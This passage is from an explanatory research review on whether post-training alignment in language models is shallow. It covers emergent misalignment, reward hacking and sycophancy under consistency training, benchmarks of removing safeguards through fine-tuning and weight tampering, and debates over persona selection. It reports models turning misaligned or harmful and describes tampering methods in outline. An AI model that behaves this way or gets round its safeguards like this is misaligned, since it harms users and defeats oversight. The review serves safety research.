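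Training on reckless medical advice gave a much worse result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning about 39% of the task, and no checkpoint had learned 90% of the task and still behaved safely. Medical advice is closer to the test questions about harm and safety, so some of this misalignment is the trained behaviour itself rather than an unexpected extension of it. The choice of data probably also explains why other researchers found the effect in very small models.

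Early stopping looks less promising in other studies. Betley and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through training and doubted that stopping early would be enough, because the model was still improving at the coding task while misalignment grew. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

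An early checkpoint can also look safer than it is. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B passed the ordinary test, but when Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, it behaved much like the fully trained one. The early-stopped DeepSeek model, however, did no worse than its secure-code counterpart.

### Does distance predict the effects of consistency training?

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) offers a possible case in which distance does carry information about alignment. Consistency training trains a model to give answers consistent with one another, often by fine-tuning it on its own answers. For example, a method might choose the model's most confident answer or have the model revise a first draft.

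Researchers first trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven methods of consistency training. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell in 63%. Sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer, fell in only 25% of runs and usually rose.

Africa and Mani suggest that the main cause is distributional shift, which they define as KL(training answers || model), averaged over prompts. They inferred this largely by elimination. An answer's selection score barely predicted whether it was misaligned, and choosing among several answers worked no better overall than using a single one. Selection therefore could not explain most of the effect, but this does not show that a larger KL produces a larger effect.

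One of their own tests makes the explanation less certain. With only one answer per prompt, the confidence method cannot select among answers, so it trains the model on its own samples. The shift then comes only from sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likelier tokens. This still reduced reward hacking by 17.1 points, compared with 19.5 at the method's best setting. Repeated training on a fixed set of its own answers can also move a model, as Chen and colleagues found for forgetting.

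The source of the answers also made a large difference. Replacing half of them with answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model shrank the average reduction in reward hacking from 24.9 points to 2.4. Replacing half with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the reduction from 19.5 points to 39.0. The size of a shift alone could predict these results only if larger shifts happened to come from the more helpful source.

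Sycophancy seems to depend more on how answers are selected and revised than on the size of the shift. Training on the model's single most likely answer lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, while having it revise a draft raised sycophancy by 7.8. A large shift may be a good reason to test a model's alignment again, but developers cannot tell from its size whether the model has become better or worse.

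### Large moves with little effect

A large weight distance can be misleading too, because rescaling or reordering hidden units can change the weights without changing the outputs. For example, suppose a hidden unit multiplies its input by 1, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies what remains by 1. Changing the two weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves the output the same for every input, but the relative weight distance is √(9² + 0.9²)/√2, or about 6.4. Scaling the weights by a factor larger than 10 would increase the distance further.

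Reordering hidden units keeps the overall norm the same, which limits how much it can increase the distance, but two copies of one model can still end up about 1.4 apart. In both examples, KL would be zero on every prompt.

Ordinary training puts little pressure on the weights to rescale a unit in this way. The rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction and plain gradient descent does not push the weights along it. Weight decay and Adam's separate step size for each weight can both add some movement of this kind.

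The two matrices in a LoRA adapter, A and B, can also change without affecting the model. Doubling B and halving A leaves their product, and therefore the model, unchanged. Rao and colleagues tracked A and B separately, so some of the movement they saw may have had no effect on the model. Comparing the products would avoid this.

Changing the weights in many other directions affects the outputs only slightly. This helps explain why weight distance predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task. It also helps explain why removing a random part of Klear-Reasoner's update did more damage than removing an equally large part that changed only the strengths of existing routes.

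For small weight changes, KL grows with the square of the distance moved. If a step in one direction produces 10,000 times less KL than an equal step in another, the weights can move 100 times as far in the first direction for the same KL. Researchers can therefore use a weight distance to limit how much behaviour could have changed only if they also know how sensitive the model is in its most sensitive direction, on the prompt that matters.

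## What does it cost to undo safety tuning, and does the cost measure depth?

Another way to judge post-training is by how much effort it takes to reverse. On this view, the more data, training steps or money someone needs to remove a model's alignment, the deeper that alignment is. This measure matters most for open models, because anyone can download the weights and train them further.

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety tuning, even by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained Llama and Qwen models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. The models' rate of unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests rose from zero to between 60% and 86%.

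### Twenty-one open models under pressure

Results like this are hard to compare because teams use different models, tests and amounts of effort. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters through the same nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attempts to remove safeguards by changing a model's weights or activations. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing.

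For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers searched for the tampered version with the highest harm score whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped by no more than 10%. Without this limit, tampering can produce a model that stops refusing but is too impaired to help anyone. When they maximised the harm score alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

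Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other teams had trained to resist tampering. One version, CRL, lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after deliberate tampering stayed at 0.85. Another, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original model.

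Defences did better against weaker tampering. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, Qwen3-8B's harm score under that attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. The defence hardly helped against the full-strength attack. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers needed only several hundred to overcome them. The effort measured in a test is therefore an upper limit on the effort required, since someone may find an easier method.

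In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were slightly more resistant to tampering than their base models. The 4-billion-parameter version had an average harm score of 0.76 under deliberate tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models had higher harm scores than their bases. Both refused about equally often, so the difference apparently came from the post-trained models giving better answers. A model can therefore look less resistant because it is more capable.

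*TamperBench* reports how harmful a model becomes within a limited search, so it also doesn't directly measure how much training it takes to undo safety tuning. Two models with a score of 0.88 may have needed very different amounts.

### Why might models spring back?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety tuning is easy to undo because there is so little alignment data. The paper treats a language model as a text compressor, since a token the model predicts well takes few bits to store. Training on several datasets then amounts to compressing them together, and a model with limited capacity saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset best.

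Suppose D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller new dataset. Adding D₃ changes how well the model fits the other two. Under the theorem that Ji and colleagues prove, the fit to D₂ changes about k times as fast as the fit to D₁, where

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If there is a thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the new data disturbs alignment about a thousand times as much as it disturbs pretrained behaviour. The researchers compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring and stretches less. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

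The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the newest one. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the frequencies of different answers follow a power law. Ji and colleagues call the second assumption the main theoretical limitation. The ratio k has also shrunk in some recent models. K2-Horizon's pretraining and mid-training together used only about 50 times as many tokens as its SFT, although safety examples may have been a small part of it.

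In one experiment, researchers saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected answers from each. They then trained later checkpoints on the earlier checkpoints' answers, and vice versa. Training loss was lower for later checkpoints trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, though in the closest case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The researchers conclude that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the two directions used different texts, and the loss would also be lower if the earlier answers were more predictable.

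The second experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Their higher starting point could explain the faster decline, but not why they ended up less safe than the other models. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

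Models also sprang back when they were taught to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so this effect is not specific to safety training.

### Traces of earlier training

Misaligned models also revert quickly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that a few steps of training on harmless answers removed most of the misbehaviour from models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

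They also found that models that had learned safety from very uniform answers lost it faster than models that had learned from varied ones, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that examples whose answers are least likely under the aligned model cause the most reversion. The number of examples is therefore only a rough measure of how much it takes to undo safety tuning.

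Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, then reversed the training until their safety scores were close to where they had started. When they trained the models on safe answers again, those that had received more safety training in the first stage relearned faster. The effect also appeared with film reviews and with misalignment, so a model that no longer seems misaligned can quickly become misaligned again.

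Two models can thus behave alike even if only one has had safety training, but that one will relearn safety faster. Undoing a behaviour is easier than erasing every trace of the training. Ji and colleagues' theory does not explain these traces. The evidence comes from SFT on small datasets with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and may not apply to a developer's full post-training.

### When the knowledge was never there

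Filtering the pretraining data can make some changes much harder to reverse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, with no noticeable loss of general ability.

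The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

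Filtering did not stop models from using information in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence or combination of defences withstood further training together with information in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The 300 million tokens amounted to less than 0.1% of the pretraining total. The researchers think good data may be the larger expense, since the datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to produce.

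Later work shows that such figures depend heavily on the measure used. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from the pretraining data of small models, then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
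|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression, which regularly interrupts pretraining with a step that makes medical text less likely, raised the cost about 20-fold in the larger model but only threefold in the smaller one.

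The larger model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens to catch up, while those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on 3,000 times as many. The models, subjects and filters all differed, but the choice of test probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts needed to answer questions.

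### Ignorance and refusal

The filtered models' long resistance to fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* does not show that they were more deeply aligned. They had not been instruction-tuned, so they had no trained habit of refusing. Whatever a model is disposed to do, teaching it the filtered material would normally take more data than removing its refusals to share what it already knows.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

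Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, offer some support for this. They compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained only on safe text with others also trained on refusals and harmful material rewritten to explain its dangers. Among the base models, those trained only on safe text were the least safe. Adding the refusals and rewritten material after 20% of pretraining worked well in the base models and after fine-tuning on mathematics.

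Developers can limit what a model knows and also train it to refuse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Yet it learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A test of how easily safety tuning can be undone should measure refusal and knowledge separately, because a model may lose its refusals quickly and still lack the knowledge to do harm.

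### Would an ordinary skill last any longer?

The ease of undoing safety training shows that it is unusually shallow only if other kinds of training are harder to undo. Many useful changes to a model are easy to make, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only a few kilobytes of information. Safety training may be easy to remove simply because models learn new behavior easily.

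Guo and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons. They trained models on science questions or the content of news articles, then gave them the same 100 harmless examples that had damaged safety.

| Model and test | Original chat model | After training on the task | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
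| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

The losses were much smaller than the rise in unsafe answers, and Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is especially fragile. But most of the science ability existed before the task training, so the table mainly shows that pretrained abilities survive further training.

A fairer test is how much of the improvement from task training remained. Task training raised the score in three of the four cases. In two of those, training on the harmless examples then lowered it below its original level. In the third, Qwen kept most of its gain on the news test. By this comparison, ordinary fine-tuned skills were not clearly more durable than safety.

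The 100 examples also damaged Llama's general abilities, lowering its MMLU score by 14 to 16 points. *TamperBench*'s 10% limit on lost ability would exclude those runs. Qwen's results separate the loss of safety from the loss of ability more clearly, since its unsafe answers rose to between 64% and 72% while its MMLU score fell by only 3 to 5 points.

Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. A single direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. This need not conflict with the finding that safety has no subspace of its own, because other abilities could depend on the same directions. But refusals are also worded much more alike than science answers, and similarly worded answers would tend to depend on similar directions anyway.

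A better control would be a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a short summary. Researchers could teach it with as many examples as they used for safety, and equally varied ones, until the model followed it as reliably. If the same later training removed the habit just as fast, being easy to remove would be a general feature of fine-tuned behaviour. The film-review experiments suggest this may be true, but they did not match the two behaviours closely enough to compare how easily each can be removed.

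### The cost of putting safety back

Safety can also be restored with few examples. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. This doesn't show that the unsafe behaviour was far shallower than the safe behaviour it had replaced, because the repair used examples chosen to teach refusal, while the damage came from unrelated data. A fair comparison would use equally targeted data to remove safety and to restore it.

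Guo and colleagues take the quick repair as a sign that the model still recognises harmful requests and has lost only the link between recognising them and refusing them. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still grew more likely through the later layers, but compliance words ended up more likely. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly reports that models' responses to harmful inputs before and after fine-tuning had correlations above 0.77, much higher than for other inputs.

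Their other evidence is weaker. Starting the answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one damaged Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. But safety training acts mostly on an answer's first few tokens, and a similar opening also made base models refuse. The apology may therefore work through something the models learned in pretraining, so its effect does not show that the safety training survived.

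Quick repair also has to be compared with a control, the number of examples that a comparable model without earlier safety training would need. The relearning test by Huang and colleagues comes close to this comparison, and it suggests that some effect of the earlier training remains.

### Changing the weights and using the model

Someone who can retrain a model has far more power over it than someone who can only write prompts. That a little retraining can undo safety tuning is therefore weak evidence of how often an unmodified model misbehaves. A model might refuse every harmful request in normal use and still stop refusing after being trained on 100 examples.

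Mistral-7B-Instruct already had a harm score of 0.64 in *TamperBench* before any tampering, so how hard it is to undo its safety training would be a poor measure of how safe it was. This difficulty also matters less if a developer keeps the model's weights private, unless the developer lets customers fine-tune it.

Accidental damage falls between these cases. Companies often adapt open models to their own work and may not check whether the result still refuses harmful requests. For them, the effect of ordinary fine-tuning is a more relevant measure of reliability than the worst damage a determined attacker could do.

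### What should a measure of reversal cost report?

A single number of steps or examples leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. A useful report would include:

- How harmful behaviour changes as the effort grows, with the effort given in examples, tokens, computing time and the cost of obtaining data.
- How widely the testers searched for cheaper ways, since the result is only an upper limit.
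- The model's behaviour before tampering, and its general abilities before and after.
- Separate results for accidental and deliberate changes, and for lost refusals and regained knowledge.
- The cost of removing a harmless behaviour that the model had learned equally well.
- The cost of restoring safety, compared with the cost of teaching it to a similar model for the first time.

Suppose a model loses half its refusals after 200 examples of ordinary fine-tuning, and loses half of an equally well-learned formatting habit after 220. The safety training would be easy to undo, but hardly easier than anything else the model had learned in the same way. If the formatting habit instead took 20,000 examples to weaken that much, that would be good reason to call the safety training unusually shallow.

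## Does a small change mean shallow alignment or a base that was already close?

Researchers who agree that post-training moved a model only slightly can still disagree about whether its good behaviour will last. Some infer from the small distance that developers have changed only the surface behaviour of a text predictor that does not share their values. Others infer that the base model had already learned a suitable character from human writing and needed only a slight adjustment. One can also reject both inferences and argue that distance is the wrong thing to measure.

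### Three readings of one distance

The thin-layer reading runs as follows:

1. Post-training changes the base model only slightly.
2. The base model predicts text of every kind and has no attachment to the values its developers want.
3. A slight change covers the base model's tendencies without replacing them.
4. Those tendencies will return under pressure or after further training.

IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* describes alignment training as "just a thin layer of censorship" over the base model. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) warn that values added only after pretraining can be a "thin overlay". A well-known cartoon of the same idea shows GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, and GPT-3 trained with human feedback as the same monster holding up a small smiling mask. According to the RLHF Book's *Shoggoths*, a Twitter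 user drew it in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared.

The selection reading starts from the same measurement:

1. Post-training changes the base model only slightly.
2. The base model can already write as many characters, including a helpful and honest one.
3. A slight change is enough to make that character the default.
4. The character's firmness comes from pretraining, so it can hold although the change was small.

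In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that post-training selects and refines a character, though they do not claim that the character will be firm. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Minder's team partly shares this view. They think an ordinary base model offers only a patchwork of characters, but one trained on a well-defined character from the start could supply firm values.

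The behavioural reading makes no assumption about what the base model contains:

1. Two models can be equally far from their bases and behave differently in new conditions.
2. Alignment depth is a matter of behaviour in new conditions.
3. Distance therefore cannot show how deep a model's alignment is.

Researchers more often apply this view in their work than state it. Marks and colleagues end by calling for theories that predict how AI systems will behave in new situations and how further training will change them. Minder's team judges the depth of alignment by how a model responds to unfamiliar dilemmas, attacks and later training.

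| Reading | What a small distance supports | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thin layer | The change was slight | The base lacks the values, and its old tendencies remain and will return |
| Selection | The change was slight | The base contains the character, training selected it, and pretraining made it firm |
| Behavioural | Nothing by itself | Models at equal distances behave differently in new conditions |

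Both explanations assume that post-training changes the model only slightly, which is true only for some training. RL usually changes the weights very little, but heavy SFT on reasoning has changed them by more than a quarter of their magnitude.

### The same distance, firm or fragile

A toy example shows why we can't use the distance to choose between the two readings. Suppose a base model refuses harmful requests 10% of the time in any format. Its log-odds of refusing are log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Post-training adds a single connection of strength 5.14, which raises the log-odds to 2.94 and the refusal rate to 95%.

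Model A's new connection responds to harmful requests in the standard chat format, while model B's responds to them in any format.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight change | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| Reverse KL, standard format | 2.0 nats | 2.0 nats |
| Refusals, standard format | 95% | 95% |
| Refusals, any other format | 10% | 95% |

KL on prompts in another format would distinguish the models, since it would be zero for A and 2.0 nats for B. But a researcher already testing that format could distinguish them more simply by counting refusals.

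The difference between A and B could also come from the base model, even if the update is the same. The same connection could switch on a character the base model already knows, and whether that character also refuses in other formats would depend on what the base had learned about it.

### The dispute over superficial alignment

A related criticism concerns the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and ability come almost wholly from pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took this to mean that a little fine-tuning should quickly bring a model to its best performance. These critics found that on many tasks models needed a good deal of fine-tuning or post-training to reach it, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete.

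*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defined as superficial whatever a base model could do after researchers adapted only its output layer. Adapting that layer was not enough for good results on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so something deeper in the network had to change.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the first criticism by including a target score in their hypothesis. They propose that a short program is enough for a pretrained model to score high on many hard tasks, though the last few points may take far more information. For example, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Pretraining matters, since the same methods reached a best GSM8K score of 67.6% with the pretrained model and 1.1% with a copy that had random weights.

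They respond to the output-layer test by arguing that knowledge can count as already present even if it can't be read out with a single linear layer. Training only the output layer also gave poor accuracy for the length of program it required.

The defence works, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than many of its supporters want. A model can learn something new from very little information. The rules of a newly invented card game might fit in a few hundred bytes, and a model that can play the game after training on them has learned a game that was not in its pretraining data, even though it relies on older abilities to play. A short program, like a small distance, is therefore consistent with both selecting existing abilities and learning new ones.

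Direct evidence on what fine-tuning can teach is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. They also cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve difficult chess puzzles.

### Does reasoning go deeper than style?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, looked for a difference between the two by extending the token comparisons of Lin and colleagues. They checked whether smaller models would have chosen the same token at each position in answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

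Disagreement between an instruction-tuned model and a base model falls as the answer grows longer and then stays low. Disagreement between the reasoning model and models without reasoning training fell to about 20% of tokens, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not as superficial as instruction-following.

This pattern helps test the selection reading, because pure selection should make disagreement fade over the course of an answer. Suppose the base model is a mixture of characters and assigns one of them probability q. If post-training simply makes the model always write as that character, the reverse KL of a whole answer can be at most log(1/q). For q = 1%, the limit is 4.6 nats, however long the answer is. After a few sentences, the base model assigns that character most of the probability, so it predicts much the same words as the post-trained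 model from then on. Instruction tuning resembles this kind of selection, but reasoning training does not.

The difference in model size could explain some of the lasting disagreement, but probably not most of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data agreed closely with the large one throughout.

A stronger reservation is that many of the words the models disagreed on were expressions such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", mostly at the beginnings of sentences. Within a sentence, disagreement dropped from about 40% to 15% over the first several tokens. When Li and colleagues let the reasoning model start sentences and a weaker model finish them, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the reasoning model's performance on four benchmarks. Reasoning training evidently affects word choice throughout an answer, unlike instruction tuning, but much of what it adds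 is a habit of stopping to reconsider, which can improve results a great deal without any new mathematical knowledge.

### Choosing a character

According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to imitate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, because predicting what someone will write requires modeling that person. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues credit this idea to earlier writers and set out to collect the evidence for it.

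In one version of the view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose one in 1,000 of the authors a base model can imitate is malicious, and that a malicious author slips flaws into code ten times as often as an ordinary one. Three flawed examples multiply the odds of malice by 1,000, which makes them about even, and six raise them to about 1,000 to 1. This would explain why fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

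Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in activation space that tracks how Assistant-like a model's current character is. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that simple classifiers detect emotion from the activations of both base and instruction-tuned models.

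Moskvoretskii's team traced four traits through 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They found a direction for each trait by subtracting average activations, as Du and colleagues did for truthfulness. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding them to the finished chat model's activations could still bring out the traits. Preference optimisation did the most to suppress evil and sycophancy, and RL added little further suppression.

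These results show that post-training reuses directions from pretraining, but not that the finished model is safe. A direction for evil that still works in the finished model is at least as consistent with the view that post-training puts a mask on a monster as with the view that it selects a good character.

A base model does not necessarily contain a good character for AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a persona. Marks and colleagues report that adding descriptions of bad AI behaviour to pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding good examples made it behave better. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter version of their post, says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default for AI assistants. But humans can be dishonest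 or cruel, so this does not mean that good behaviour is the default.

### Objections to persona selection

One complaint is that the theory explains results only after they are known. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If the fine-tuned models had stayed well behaved, the commenter argued, the theory's supporters would have counted that as a success too.

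One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate. The author also pointed to models trained to use archaic bird names, which then answered as if it were the 19th century, for example by listing the number of U.S. states as 38. The reader granted that this case was harder to explain away.

The complaint has some force, as the insecure-code calculation shows. Careless programmers who introduce the same flaws just as often would explain the examples equally well, and if they are much more common, most of the added probability goes to them. The theory's prediction depends on how often each kind of author writes such code, and nobody had estimated those frequencies in advance.

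Another objection is that the Assistant may not account for everything the model does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, like the shoggoth with its mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple "router" might learn to switch characters to serve a goal such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters has that goal. *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* objects that the shoggoth image assumes a single coherent being behind the mask.

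The answer affects what post-training can achieve. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* explains that aligning the character might be most of what alignment requires if the operating-system picture is right, but would not be enough if something else drives the model's behaviour.

Current evidence does not settle this. Claude Opus 4.6, when given a request for a poem without the usual chat formatting, continued it as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. But in another test, the text described a user flipping a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, its base model typically split the probability about evenly between the two results.

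Post-training had thus changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's own replies. This counts against the idea that post-training adds only a layer confined to the chat format, and against the idea that the model is still a neutral predictor. Marks and colleagues note that the network might have acquired preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits might carry over into other text.

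The sharpest disagreement is about the effects of much heavier RL. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona selection roughly works today, but argues that it will fail for superintelligent AI. It reasons that the pretraining data contains no real example of such a system, so RL would have to build abilities that no learned character has, through a process very unlike human growth. A commenter replied that the motives reinforced throughout post-training would mostly persist as the model became more capable. In the LessWrong discussion of Marks and colleagues' post, another reader expected heavy RL to distort the Assistant gradually, for example by stretching what it counts as honest.

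Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly draws out what the base model already has, but that one argument for this view may weaken as post-training grows. They had not noticed the view becoming less useful for predicting behaviour during 2025, and find it plausible that it will stay as useful as it has been. The small RL distances in open models offer limited reassurance, because most of those models are far smaller than the systems the dispute is about.

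### The same post-training on different bases

Minder's team ran the most informative experiment on where firmness comes from. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and gave them all the same SFT. The team inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. These reflections commented on the text in the light of a constitution, a written set of principles, and added only 0.55% to the training text. "Early" models were trained on them throughout pretraining, "late" models only in its final stage, and other models never.

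The early models chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late ones. In smaller models with less pretraining, the gap was about 4 points. The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

In a further test, the researchers traced some of this content to pretraining by removing every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Early models still cited the missing articles, at 21% of their usual rate on average, while models without reflections never did. But the advantage in moral dilemmas appeared only when the SFT answers were written in the same character as the reflections, so post-training can fail to select the right character even when the base contains it.

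The results for refusals were different. Late reflections protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones. Changing a marker in the chat format broke refusals in every model but barely affected the value scores. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. The value scores also fell, but the early models still scored higher. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry training kept the success rate at about 2%.

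One round of post-training therefore left the models with fairly firm values and fragile refusals. This fits the selection reading for values and the thin-layer reading for refusals. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers measured values by the probabilities a model gave to multiple-choice options and refusals by what it wrote. The same damage could show up more strongly in one test than in the other. The bases may also have moved different distances, even though they were trained on the same SFT data.

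Minder's team goes further and concludes that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining, but experiments with one kind of SFT on small models cannot establish that. The early models' values closely resembled those of aligned frontier models, whose developers may have produced those values by other methods, including much heavier post-training.

### Where the readings part

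Several observations could separate the thin-layer and selection readings, and some already exist.

| Observation | Thin layer predicts | Selection predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same post-training on different bases | Similar fragility | Firmness depends on the base | Values depended on the base; refusals were fragile in all |
| Dilemmas outside the training data | Base tendencies return | The character carries over | Better choices with early reflections and matching SFT |
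| Narrow training on bad behaviour | Safety wears off | Another coherent character emerges | Signs of both after training on insecure code |

The last row needs a control, because a base model's existing tendencies could be mistaken for a new character. Betley and colleagues provide one by training base models on secure and insecure code. Their results suggest that lost safety training is not the whole cause.

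Forward KL predicted forgetting fairly well in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, so a model's distance from its base can carry some information about its behaviour on other tasks. A similar study of alignment could test the behavioural reading, which claims that only behaviour counts. It would take models that refuse equally often in ordinary use but lie at different distances from their bases. Researchers would put them all through the same new formats, attacks and further training, then check whether the distance improved on predictions from ordinary behavioural tests. If it did, the claim would be too strong.
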